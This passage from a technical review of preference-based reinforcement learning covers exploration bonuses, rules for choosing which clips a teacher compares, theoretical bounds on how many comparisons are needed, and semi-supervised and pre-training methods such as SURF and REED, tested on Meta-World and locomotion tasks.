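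PEBBLE also matched SAC on six manipulation tasks from Meta-World, but with far more comparisons. It was allowed 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons on four of the tasks and 25,000 or 50,000 on the other two, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

PEBBLE did worse in later tests that allowed fewer comparisons. *SENIOR* allowed 1,000 comparisons on two Meta-World tasks and 250 on four others, and PEBBLE's average success rate was 53%.

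The results with human teachers are more striking but harder to interpret. A simulated hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, a pole on a cart learned to swing round like a windmill from 50, and a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. Lee and colleagues made the comparisons themselves, in an hour or less per behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 comparisons for their backflip, 18 times as many, but this ratio does not measure what PEBBLE contributed because nobody ran the two methods side by side on this task. The two teams used different learning algorithms, ways of choosing clips and standards for a good enough flip.

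### Exploring where the reward models disagree

Once the comparisons begin, PEBBLE's agent stops seeking novelty and explores only through the randomness that SAC keeps in its actions. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) proposed RUNE, an exploration bonus that continues during training and depends on how uncertain the reward remains after the teacher's comparisons.

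PEBBLE already trains three reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random parameters. Where the comparisons settle the matter, the three should agree. RUNE's reward for a step is

total = mean of the three predictions + β × their standard deviation

so the agent gets a little extra for going where the models disagree. Those visits produce clips that the teacher can then compare, which should settle the disagreement and remove the bonus. β starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed fraction at every training step. Relabelling covers the bonus as well, since a refit changes the disagreement along with the mean.

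Suppose the three models predict 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32 for one action and −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 for another. Both means are 0.30, but the standard deviations are 0.016 and 0.41. With the bonus added, the totals are 0.301 and 0.320, so the agent leans towards the second action. If the second action's mean were 0.27, its total would be only 0.290, and the agent would favour the first. The models' outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus cannot exceed about 0.05 per step. This is enough to decide between options that look almost equally good, but not enough to draw the agent to places where all three models predict low values.

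Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World with a synthetic teacher and five runs per setting. The table gives average success rates at the end of training. They used PEBBLE for the first six tasks and an on-policy method based on PPO for the last.

| Task | Comparisons (full / half) | No bonus, full | No bonus, half | RUNE, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 / 5,000 | 98% | 94% | 99% |
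| Sweep Into | 10,000 / 5,000 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 / 2,500 | 66% | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 / 2,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 / 500 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 / 500 | 94% | 86% | 99% |
| Button Press (PPO) | 20,000 / 10,000 | 46% | 35% | 51% |

With half as many comparisons, agents with the bonus did at least as well on every task as agents without it. This consistency is encouraging, but the differences on individual tasks are uncertain. On Door Close with 500 comparisons, agents without the bonus scored 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The gain to 100% may therefore be due to a single run. Liang and colleagues also tuned how fast the bonus shrinks and reported the best setting, while the plain method has no such setting.

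Three older exploration bonuses also made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE sped it up more. One of the older bonuses rewards state entropy throughout training, and the other two reward the agent for reaching states that a learned model of the environment predicts badly or inconsistently. On Door Open, the reward that RUNE's agents learned was also closer to the true reward, which supports the claim that the extra visits led to more informative comparisons.

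With all such bonuses, the agent optimises the sum of the bonus and the task reward. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) argues that this complicates credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions earned which rewards.

### Planning with a learned model

With RUNE, the agent learns that a place is worth exploring only after it has been there, collected the bonus and updated its Q-function. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an agent that can plan a route to uncertain places because it predicts the results of its actions. Alongside its reward model and Q-function, the agent learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It keeps several copies of all three and measures uncertainty by how much the copies' predictions differ.

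Before every action, the planner samples 512 possible action sequences, each 7 or 11 steps long, and uses the dynamics model to predict where each would lead. The score of a sequence is

sum over steps of γᵗ × (reward + λ₁ × reward uncertainty + λ₂ × dynamics uncertainty) + γᴴ × (final value + λ₃ × value uncertainty)

where t counts the steps, H is the length of the sequence, and the final value is the Q-function's estimate of everything that comes after it. The program adjusts the three weights λ automatically during training. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats the process, six rounds in all. The agent then takes only the first action of the resulting plan and starts again from wherever it ends up. With 7-step sequences, this means predicting about 21,500 steps for every real one. Once the comparisons run out, the agent stops planning and acts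 from an ordinary learned policy, which is much faster.

Earlier model-based work on learning from preferences relied on demonstrations and a pretrained dynamics model. UBP2 starts with no data and no trained models.

On ten Meta-World tasks, with between 500 and 10,000 comparisons from a synthetic teacher, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1% and RUNE 60.8%. These rates are averaged over all of training, so an agent that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same level late. The gap is therefore evidence of better sample efficiency more than of better final performance. UBP2's advantage was largest on some of the harder tasks, such as opening a drawer (77.7% against 35.9%) and hammering a nail (29.9% against 4.6%). RUNE was slightly ahead on pressing a coffee machine's button.

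The same planner with all its uncertainty terms switched off, and with an ordinary way of choosing clips, averaged 62.6%. That is barely better than RUNE, so having a dynamics model was not enough to explain the gain. Nabail and colleagues also removed one component at a time:

| Removed from the full method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.1% |
| Reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
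| Value uncertainty in planning | 74.3% |
| Dynamics uncertainty in planning | 69.8% |
| UBP2's own way of choosing clips | 69.3% |

Reward uncertainty, the basis of RUNE, made the least difference here. With five runs per task, a gap of 0.6 points is indistinguishable from chance. Reward uncertainty could still be useful, because UBP2 also uses it to choose clips, and that part stayed in place. But uncertainty about how the environment works seems to have guided the agent's exploration better.

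Nabail and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's total shortfall against the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a planner that always finds the best plan and statistical models whose uncertainty estimates are reliable. The neural networks used in the experiments guarantee neither, and the researchers acknowledge this for the uncertainty estimates.

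The accuracy of its predictions limits how well the approach works. When the agent worked from camera images instead of exact positions, UBP2 did better than the model-free methods at making a simulated walker walk but worse at making a cheetah run. Planning further ahead can also hurt performance. On the sweeping task, planning 11 steps ahead instead of 7 lowered the average from 36.4% to 15.0%, perhaps because prediction errors build up along the sequence.

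### When novelty is the wrong guide

PEBBLE's exploration reward treats all differences between states alike. This is reasonable for a robot with a few joints and little else around it, since most new postures are related to movement. It is less reasonable in larger state spaces. If each dimension of the state has ten distinguishable values, two dimensions make 100 combinations and ten make 10 billion. An agent exploring for 10,000 steps can visit at most one in a million of those 10 billion, and the reward doesn't steer it towards the ones that matter for the task.

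*Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear failure of this kind. A four-legged "ant" must learn to walk and then find its way around two corners of a maze, and it receives a reward only at the target. PEBBLE's agent never received a positive reward, and its exploration phase brought no benefit. An ant can reach many new states by waving its legs near the starting point. The paper's own method did learn the task, but it used the environment's reward as well as preferences, and its simulated teacher preferred runs that got past markers at the two corners, which amounts to showing the agent the route.

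Maximising entropy can lead to poor exploration even in a tiny environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a three-state example in which every policy that maximises the entropy of its visits picks an uninformative random state and stays there, because random variation raises entropy whether or not there is anything to learn from it. Another known weakness is that the agent tends to spend too long in regions of low value. According to *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a 2023 method addresses this by grouping states by their estimated value and maximising entropy within each group.

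A bonus based on reward uncertainty can still encourage visits to irrelevant states, even though it depends on the teacher's answers and so should be more selective. The reward models' predictions can differ for a state simply because no comparison has included it. The predictions can also agree and all be wrong, which leaves no bonus where one is needed. Wang and colleagues argue that RUNE's bonus does not guarantee deep exploration in long tasks with large state spaces, though they did not test it.

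*SENIOR* tested RUNE on six Meta-World tasks with small budgets. RUNE's success rate averaged 60%, compared with PEBBLE's 53%, but it did worse than PEBBLE on two of the tasks. The larger gap was in turning a door lock, where RUNE succeeded 54% of the time and PEBBLE 82%. Maps of where the robot's hand had been during training showed no obvious concentration around the lock.

SENIOR instead computes a bonus by dividing how common a hand position is in the teacher's comparison data by how common it is in the agent's recent experience. The bonus is highest where the comparisons suggest the task takes place but the agent has seldom been. Within 200,000 steps, the agent was concentrating on the area around the lock. SENIOR averaged 86% over the six tasks when built on PEBBLE, although part of that gain came from a new way of choosing clips. However, the bonus is close to zero for any position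 that appears in none of the compared clips. In a task like the ant maze, where no early clip comes near the target, the agent would still need a demonstration or luck to get started.

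## Choosing which clips to compare

Exploration determines which clips exist, but the program still has to pick a few pairs from the hundreds of thousands available. It could pick them at random. Many researchers have tried to improve on random selection, but this has been surprisingly hard with deep reward models.

### The ideal question and its substitutes

The best pair of clips to ask the teacher about is the one whose comparison would improve the agent most. To find it, the program would suppose, for each candidate pair, that the teacher prefers the first clip, then refit the reward model, retrain the agent and measure the improvement. It would repeat this for the opposite answer and weight the two improvements by how likely each answer is. A store of 1,000 clips contains 499,500 pairs, so this would take 999,000 training runs. Measuring the improvement also requires the true reward,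 which nobody has. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues described choosing pairs by this expected value of information as the ideal but left it to future work. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues call the search for optimal questions computationally intractable.

In practice, the program draws a large batch of random pairs, gives each a cheap score and sends the top few to the teacher. The main rules are:

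- Uniform sampling skips the scoring and picks pairs at random.
- Ensemble disagreement asks each of several reward models for the chance that the teacher prefers the first clip, and picks the pairs where these predictions vary most.
- Entropy measures how unsure a single prediction p is, using H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%.
- Coverage ignores the predictions. It treats each pair as a point in space, made by stringing together all the states in both clips, and picks points so that no pair in the batch is far from a chosen one.
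- Expected information gain estimates how much the answer would reveal about which reward model is right.

Some programs combine two rules, for example by keeping the most uncertain pairs and then spreading the final choice across them.

With several equally credible reward models, the information gain is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose three models give the first clip in one pair (the disputed pair) a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being preferred. In another pair (the toss-up pair), all three give the first clip a 0.5 chance.

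| | Disputed pair | Toss-up pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average of the three entropies | 0.65 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |
| Standard deviation of the predictions | 0.33 | 0 |

The average prediction has the same entropy for both pairs, but only the teacher's answer about the disputed pair can show which model is right. If the teacher prefers the first clip in that pair, the three models' credibility changes from a third each to 60%, 33% and 7%. Either answer about the toss-up pair leaves all three at a third.

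Disagreement also favours the disputed pair, but it doesn't always match information gain. Predictions of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have the same spread as predictions of 0.99, 0.79 and 0.59, but the first set gives an information gain of 0.08 bits and the second 0.14. The same spread gives more information when predictions are close to 0 or 1, because an answer to which a model gave a 1% probability almost rules that model out.

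However, all these figures assume that one of the three models is right. If all three predict 0.5 only because their training data included nothing like these clips, training on the answer could still improve them a lot, even though the calculated gain is zero.

### Conflicting results

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose clips and found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues reported that it was no better than random choice in Atari games and slowed reward model updates, so they went back to choosing clips at random.

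The results in *B-Pref* were more favourable. Lee and colleagues tried several rules with PEBBLE on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs per rule and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons. Disagreement and entropy did better than uniform sampling, but coverage did no better and took longer to compute.

Later studies have had mixed results. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), disagreement beat random choice on a dataset of random half-cheetah movements, whether the reward model started from 25, 50 or 100 comparisons. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with conflicting preferences, found only a modest gain from entropy, even when the program could choose from ten times as many pairs as it needed, and found that the amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered more. In *OPRIDE*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026),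 disagreement beat random choice on three of seven robot-arm tasks.

Poor estimates of uncertainty are one likely cause. Christiano and colleagues described the variance across their ensemble as a crude approximation, and the half-cheetah results fit this explanation. Selecting clips by disagreement helped most when training began with 50 comparisons. They suggested that 25 were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement was informative, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without this selection.

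*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) used a simpler reward model, learning people's driving preferences as weights on four features. Random questions did badly because many of them were redundant. A program can track its uncertainty about four weights well enough to tell which questions are redundant, but this is much harder with thousands of network parameters.

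Task difficulty may also matter, since no rule for choosing clips can show an advantage on a task where random comparisons already suffice. The four-legged robot is fairly hard to control, with 58 sensor readings and 12 action values. But some Atari games are also hard, and choosing by disagreement didn't help there.

Pairs that the reward model is uncertain about are often near-ties, but comparing them can still be useful. Lee and colleagues tested this with a synthetic teacher that could call two clips equally good. Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy produced more ties than the other rules did, yet the agents performed better. A tie is informative because training on it brings the two clips' summed rewards closer together. This may not hold for human teachers, who are presumably more likely to make mistakes when two clips are almost equally good.

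### Asking about what the agent does now

All these rules except uniform sampling and coverage try to make the reward model more certain, but the ideal question is one whose answer improves the agent. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this difference explains the disappointing results. An off-policy method such as PEBBLE draws clips from stored experience, much of which comes from earlier versions of the policy. A robot that can already walk gains little from learning which of two falls from early in training was better, even if the reward model is uncertain about them.

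Hu and colleagues illustrated the problem with an agent that moves across a flat square towards a goal, using only eight comparisons of five-step clips. Uniform sampling and disagreement-based sampling both tended to pick clips from places that the current policy rarely visited. The agent learned faster when the comparisons were about its recent movements. On three simulated walking and running tasks, they also found that the current policy would have been unlikely to produce the clips that PEBBLE selected.

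Their method, QPA (query-policy alignment), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It picks clips at random from the agent's latest episodes, usually the last ten.
2. It draws half of each batch for training the Q-function from those same episodes and half from the whole replay buffer, so that the Q-function gets more practice where the reward model is most accurate.
3. It cuts each compared pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label.

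The method needs only one reward model because it doesn't estimate uncertainty. The table shows average scores and standard deviations over five runs with a synthetic teacher. The first five rows give returns, and the last three give success rates as percentages.

| Task | Comparisons | SAC with true reward | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 949 ± 22 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 |
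| Cheetah, run | 100 | 812 ± 60 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 925 ± 20 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 660 ± 129 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 503 ± 86 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 100 ± 0 | 74 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 92 ± 17 | 58 ± 41 | 65 ± 43 |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 100 ± 0 | 80 ± 40 | 84 ± 15 |

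QPA performed better on every task, but only its gain on the walking task is large compared with the spread between runs. On the robot-arm tasks, a single failed run could account for the difference.

The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of clips, because QPA also changes how the agent trains. Hu and colleagues therefore added only QPA's way of choosing clips to PEBBLE on three walking and running tasks, which improved performance considerably. When they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer instead of recent episodes, performance fell. Widening the window to 50 episodes removed the benefit on the Quadruped running task. They suggest that a very narrow window can also be a problem, because its clips are too similar.

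They also tried 100 comparisons from two people on the Cheetah task, and QPA again learned more than PEBBLE.

Misalignment can't be the whole explanation, however. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy methods don't have this problem, because those methods take their clips from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, and choosing clips by disagreement still hurt performance on some of their tasks. Ibarz and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm but took their clips from the latest round of play, and choosing by disagreement didn't help them either.

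If the teacher judges only what the agent already does, the reward model learns little about better behaviour that the agent hasn't tried. QPA relies on the randomness in SAC's actions to find such behaviour, and performance dropped when Hu and colleagues removed the part of SAC that encourages this randomness.

QPA did less well in independent tests. On the six Meta-World tasks in *SENIOR*, its average success rate was 53%, the same as PEBBLE's. It did better than PEBBLE at turning a door lock (90% against 82%) and pressing a handle (80% against 42%), but worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). On Door Unlock, it succeeded 28% of the time with 1,000 comparisons, compared with 80% with 2,000 in QPA's original paper.

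### Picking clips that are easy to tell apart

*SENIOR* selects pairs of clips with plenty of motion in different directions, to make them easier for the human teacher to compare. The robot arm may hardly move in an uncertain clip, which gives the teacher little to judge, and two clips of nearly the same movement are hard to compare.

The program first estimates how densely the positions of the robot's hand cluster within each clip. The density is high when the hand hovers around one spot and low when it sweeps across the table. The motion score of a pair is 1 divided by the sum of these densities over all the steps in both clips. The program keeps the 30% of candidate pairs with the highest scores.

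It then finds the main direction of movement in each remaining clip, using principal component analysis (a standard way to find the line along which a set of points varies most). The similarity of two clips is

d = v₀ · v₁

where v₀ and v₁ are arrows of length 1 along the two main directions. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The teacher gets the pairs with the lowest d. One weakness is that principal component analysis finds a line, not which way the hand moved along it. Unless the program settles the sign in some other way, two identical movements could get a d of −1.

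The paper tested this rule and SENIOR's exploration bonus, separately and together, by adding them to MRN, another preference-based method. Each alone improved on plain MRN, and MRN learned fastest with both. The selection rule accounted for most of the improvement on the door-lock task, while the bonus mattered more on the handle-pressing task.

The synthetic teacher in these experiments never made mistakes, so it could compare two nearly identical clips as reliably as two very different ones. Easier judgements therefore cannot explain the gains. Clips with more movement may instead provide more information about the task. No one has tested whether the rule also reduces people's mistakes, which was much of the reason for it. Fewer mistakes could matter a lot, because performance fell sharply when the researchers made 10% of the answers wrong.

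The rule also assumes that large hand movements are a good guide to which clips to compare. That is reasonable for opening doors and windows, but for threading a needle or holding a cup still, the important differences would be small, and the rule would tend to discard them.

### Choosing from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and collects no new data. QPA's rule cannot be applied because no current policy is acting in the environment. OPRIDE instead selects the comparison that would be most informative about the best policy the dataset can support.

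After each answer, OPRIDE trains several reward models on random resamples of the comparisons, and then a value function for each reward model. For two value functions V₁ and V₂, the score of clips A and B is

| (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |

and the program asks about the pair with the highest score. Suppose V₁ gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 4, while V₂ gives them 5 and 9. Then V₁ favours A by 6 and V₂ favours B by 4, and the score is 10. If V₁ were simply 5 points higher than V₂ everywhere, the score would be 0, which is sensible because a comparison couldn't reveal that difference.

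Yang and colleagues use values instead of rewards because two reward models can disagree strongly about situations that no good policy would reach. Settling that disagreement would improve the reward model without changing what the agent does. A value function also accounts for later consequences, so small but lasting differences in reward add up.

OPRIDE averaged 65.3 across ten Meta-World tasks with only ten comparisons per task. An older method that also selects pairs to gain information about the best policy averaged 57.0, and one that selects pairs by reward disagreement averaged 30.4. On six mazes for a four-legged "ant", the averages were 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1, in the same order.

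OPRIDE also plans less far ahead where its value estimates are uncertain, so these averages don't isolate the choice of clips. Another experiment kept that feature and changed only the selection rule. Over seven tasks, random choice averaged 58, reward disagreement 57 and value disagreement 83. Most of the gain came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, where value disagreement scored almost 80 and the other rules scored below 30. This is probably the clearest evidence so far that the choice of clips can matter a great deal.

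But ten answers carry at most ten bits of information, so much of what the agent knows must come from the dataset. Offline algorithms keep the agent close to recorded behaviour, and if some of that behaviour is good, the agent can do well even with a meaningless reward. Yang and colleagues checked this by setting every reward to zero. On the object-pushing task, the agent scored 57.5 with zero rewards and 59.1 with OPRIDE, so the comparisons contributed almost nothing. On sweeping, it scored 29.0 with zero rewards and 78.5 with OPRIDE.

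### Better estimates of uncertainty

If poor uncertainty estimates are the cause, better ones should help. Estimating information gain requires a sample of plausible reward models, and an ensemble of three or five is a very small sample. A Bayesian method would keep a full probability distribution over the reward model's parameters and draw as many models from it as needed, but this is computationally demanding even for small networks. A reward model with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 5,400 parameters. Even a simple bell-shaped distribution over them would need a table of 29 million numbers to record how they vary together.

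Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make this manageable by letting the parameters vary in only 200 directions. They first train the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and record its parameters along the way. A standard matrix calculation then finds the directions in which the parameters changed most. Any reward model that the method considers has the form

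θ = θ* + Az

where θ is the full list of parameters, θ* is its value at the end of the brief training, z is a list of 200 numbers, and A is a fixed matrix that turns z into changes in all the parameters. The table for z has only 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a technique long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the distribution over z without going back to earlier comparisons. The program then draws 100 reward models from this distribution and computes the information gain of each candidate pair.

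Zhou and Biyik tested it on 12 robot and maze datasets, with 60 synthetic comparisons each and 12 runs per task. Overall, it predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty, and it trained about five times as fast as an ensemble. They also tried several selection rules with each of the five methods. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with every method, while disagreement and entropy sometimes did worse.

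But the agents hardly benefited. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods performed similarly, at or slightly below the level of policies trained on the true reward. Offline training may hide differences between reward models, as the zero-reward experiments suggest. Still, as Hu and colleagues also argue, a reward model that predicts the teacher's answers better doesn't necessarily produce a better agent.

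The synthetic answers in the main experiments followed the Bradley–Terry model. With answers from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between people, which their bell-shaped distribution can't represent because it has only one peak.

### What the theory guarantees

Theorists have asked how many comparisons an agent needs in order to find a nearly optimal policy. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm that explores by acting on random guesses about the reward. In each round, it draws random reward weights, trains a policy for them, and asks the teacher to compare a run of this policy with a run of the previous one. The draws vary most in directions that past comparisons have said little about. After enough rounds, the algorithm outputs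 the policy that is best for the average of its fitted rewards. With high probability, this policy is within ε of the best possible return after a number of comparisons of order

κ × d³ / ε²

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features in the reward, and κ measures how lopsided comparisons can get. If the most one-sided comparison possible has a Bradley–Terry probability of P, then κ = 1 / [P(1 − P)]. This is about 5 when P is 73%, and about 100 when P is 99%. One-sided comparisons make the problem harder because the teacher almost always gives the same answer, which says little about the size of the difference. Halving ε requires four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features requires eight times as many.

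The same paper compares this result with earlier ones. A bound by Zhan and colleagues grows with d² instead of d³, but it has an extra term that depends on the numbers of states and actions, and their method requires solving an optimisation problem for which no efficient algorithm is available. Wu and Sun avoided that optimisation problem in 2023, also by exploring at random, but only for environments with linear dynamics. Their bound on the total shortfall over T rounds of learning grows as d³ × √(κT). Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the d³ in that expression to d to the power 1.5, which lowers this factor from 64 to 8 when there are four features.

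Careful selection can't always reduce the number of questions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, any algorithm whose total shortfall grows only as √T must ask a number of questions proportional to T. In easier cases, fewer questions can be enough. A second version of their algorithm collects a batch of pairs before asking any questions, then repeatedly picks the pair that adds most to what the earlier comparisons cover. It stops once the chosen pairs are as informative, by this measure, as the whole batch. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version performed best and needed far fewer comparisons than the others.

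Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's shortfall for an idealised version of OPRIDE. The bound has two parts, one that shrinks as the dataset grows and another that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, so extra comparisons can't make up for a poor dataset.

These guarantees rest on assumptions that deep preference-based learning doesn't meet. The κ × d³ / ε² bound requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, a teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly when comparing whole runs, and a learning algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given. PPO and SAC aren't guaranteed to find such a policy, and a deep reward model has no fixed list of features. Setting d to the number of network parameters doesn't make the bound apply, because the network's output is not a weighted sum of its parameters. Even if it did, the 5,400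 parameters of Zhou and Biyik's small network would make d³ more than 150 billion.

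## Getting more from each comparison

A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss, however well the program chooses its questions. If one answer has a 90% chance beforehand, the expected information drops to 0.47 bits. A teacher who gets a random 10% of answers wrong can supply at most 0.53 bits per comparison. Allowing ties as a third answer raises the maximum to 1.58 bits, but only comparisons that end in ties a third of the time can reach it.

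Each two-way comparison provides at most one bit of information, so 1,000 comparisons provide at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about the size of a short text message. PEBBLE's reward models have three layers of 256 units, with about 131,000 adjustable weights between those layers alone. A network of that size easily overfits, matching every answer it has seen but predicting new ones badly.

The answers don't have to determine every weight in the reward model, so comparing the number of bits with the number of weights exaggerates the difficulty. Networks tend towards smooth functions, and the reward only has to be right about behaviour that the agent might try. But something else has to determine whatever the answers don't. Researchers have tried using unlabelled clips, answers from earlier tasks and limits on how the reward model trains, and some have changed the question they ask.

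### Letting the reward model label clips

The replay buffer contains far more clips than the teacher will ever see. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, put these to use by letting the reward model label some of them itself, an approach called semi-supervised learning:

1. The program draws random pairs of unlabelled clips, 10 times as many as the teacher has labelled, or 100 times as many if the budget is under 1,000 comparisons.
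2. The reward model predicts the teacher's choice for each pair. If it gives one clip a chance above 99% (99.9% on some tasks), the program treats the prediction as an answer, known as a pseudo-label. It drops the other pairs.
3. The reward model trains on real answers and pseudo-labels together.

SURF also crops clips to get several training examples from each real answer. It takes a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps from each 60-step clip in a pair, using the same length for both, and keeps the teacher's label. This assumes that the teacher would have given the same answer about the shorter clips, which is usually reasonable, but not if the gripper reaches the handle only in the last three steps.

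On one Meta-World task with a few hundred comparisons, SURF's success rate was close to 100% and PEBBLE's was about 50%. On a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500. Pseudo-labels and cropping each helped a simulated walker that learned from 100 comparisons, and using both helped most. Adding random noise to the states, a common way to create more training data, made the walker perform worse.

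Ibarz and colleagues had reported in 2018 that semi-supervised training of the reward model did not help their Atari agents. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a pseudo-label contains no new information from the teacher. The program computes it from the reward model, so it adds only the assumption that the model's most confident predictions are right and should become more confident.

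When that assumption fails, mistakes can reinforce themselves. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a 99% chance of being preferred, but the teacher would prefer B. The pseudo-label pushes the summed rewards further apart in the wrong direction, though only with a strength of about 0.01, whereas the teacher's answer would push them the other way with a strength of 0.99. But the teacher may never see this pair, because SURF selects pairs on which its reward models disagree, and they may all agree on this one. Meanwhile, the mistake spreads to similar clips, some of which then pass the 99% threshold and also become training data.

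A high threshold slows this down. Two summed rewards must differ by 4.6 to reach 99% confidence, compared with 2.9 for 95%. Park and colleagues found that performance varied little with thresholds between 97% and 99.9%, but fell at 95%. The protection depends on the model being right when it is confident, which may be harder to achieve with Atari screens than with joint positions. But images alone can't be the obstacle, since SURF also improved on PEBBLE when simulated robots learned from camera images.

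### Learning before the teacher answers

Unlabelled experience also records what each action led to, and a model can learn from this without a teacher. An ordinary reward model has to learn from comparisons alone that two different-looking actions have the same outcome. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, proposed REED, which trains the reward model in advance to recognise such actions as equivalent.

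REED's networks turn each state and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises them. A small network then uses this embedding to predict the embedding of the next state. Before each round of questions, the program trains these networks on every step in the replay buffer. The reward model then needs only a simple layer on top of the embedding, and the program trains that layer on the comparisons.

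One version of REED scores a prediction by how closely its direction matches that of the real next state's embedding. If every state gets the same embedding, every prediction is perfect, but the embeddings give the reward model no information. This collapse happened often on Meta-World, where successive observations look much alike. The contrastive version requires the prediction to match the real next state better than it matches other states in the batch, which is impossible if all the embeddings are the same.

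Metcalf and colleagues measured average return over all of training as a fraction of SAC's. With 50 comparisons on a walking task, the two versions of REED scored 0.62 and 0.66, while PEBBLE scored 0.21. On a running task, they scored 0.70 and 0.63, against PEBBLE's 0.35. The abstract states that REED with 50 comparisons performs as well as PEBBLE does with 500, which overstates the results. The claim holds for one version on a four-legged robot (0.65, against PEBBLE's 0.56 with 500), but PEBBLE with 500 comparisons scored higher on the walking and running tasks, at 0.74 and 0.86. The gains on Meta-World were smaller.

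The researchers also trained reward models on a different side task, recognising altered versions of the same image. This hardly helped when there were few comparisons, so the benefit seems to come from knowledge of the dynamics rather than from just any extra training.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the cruder fact that random behaviour is nearly always bad. In their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training, a random policy acts for 50,000 steps. The program gives every step the lowest possible reward and trains the reward model to predict it. It then copies the steps into the agent's replay buffer and briefly trains the agent before the teacher makes any comparisons. Without this last stage, the teacher's first comparisons would cover the same random behaviour that the reward model has just been trained to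 score low.

The method was added to PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net (described below) and tested on nine tasks. It significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and significantly harmed none. Chance alone would produce only a few such improvements. Poor behaviour from a related task worked about as well. In one test, a half-trained policy for standing supplied the data for learning to walk.

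Sixteen people then taught agents to swing up a pendulum, using 40 comparisons, or a pole on a cart, using 48. On both tasks, agents with the pre-training did significantly better than plain PEBBLE agents in speed or final performance. Tests like this are uncommon. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half involved any participants besides the authors.

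The method needs someone to know the lowest reward and to be fairly sure that random behaviour earns it. If a robot's task is to hold a cup still, a few random twitches may be close to what the teacher wants, but the pre-training would still give them the lowest reward.

### Reusing answers from earlier tasks

A reward model trained on windows and drawers has learned something about handles that should also apply to doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which searches for starting parameters from which a little training achieves a lot. Write ψ for the reward model's parameters, Dᵢ for the comparisons from task i, L for the usual loss and α for the size of a training step. The program looks for the ψ that minimises

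sum over tasks of L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

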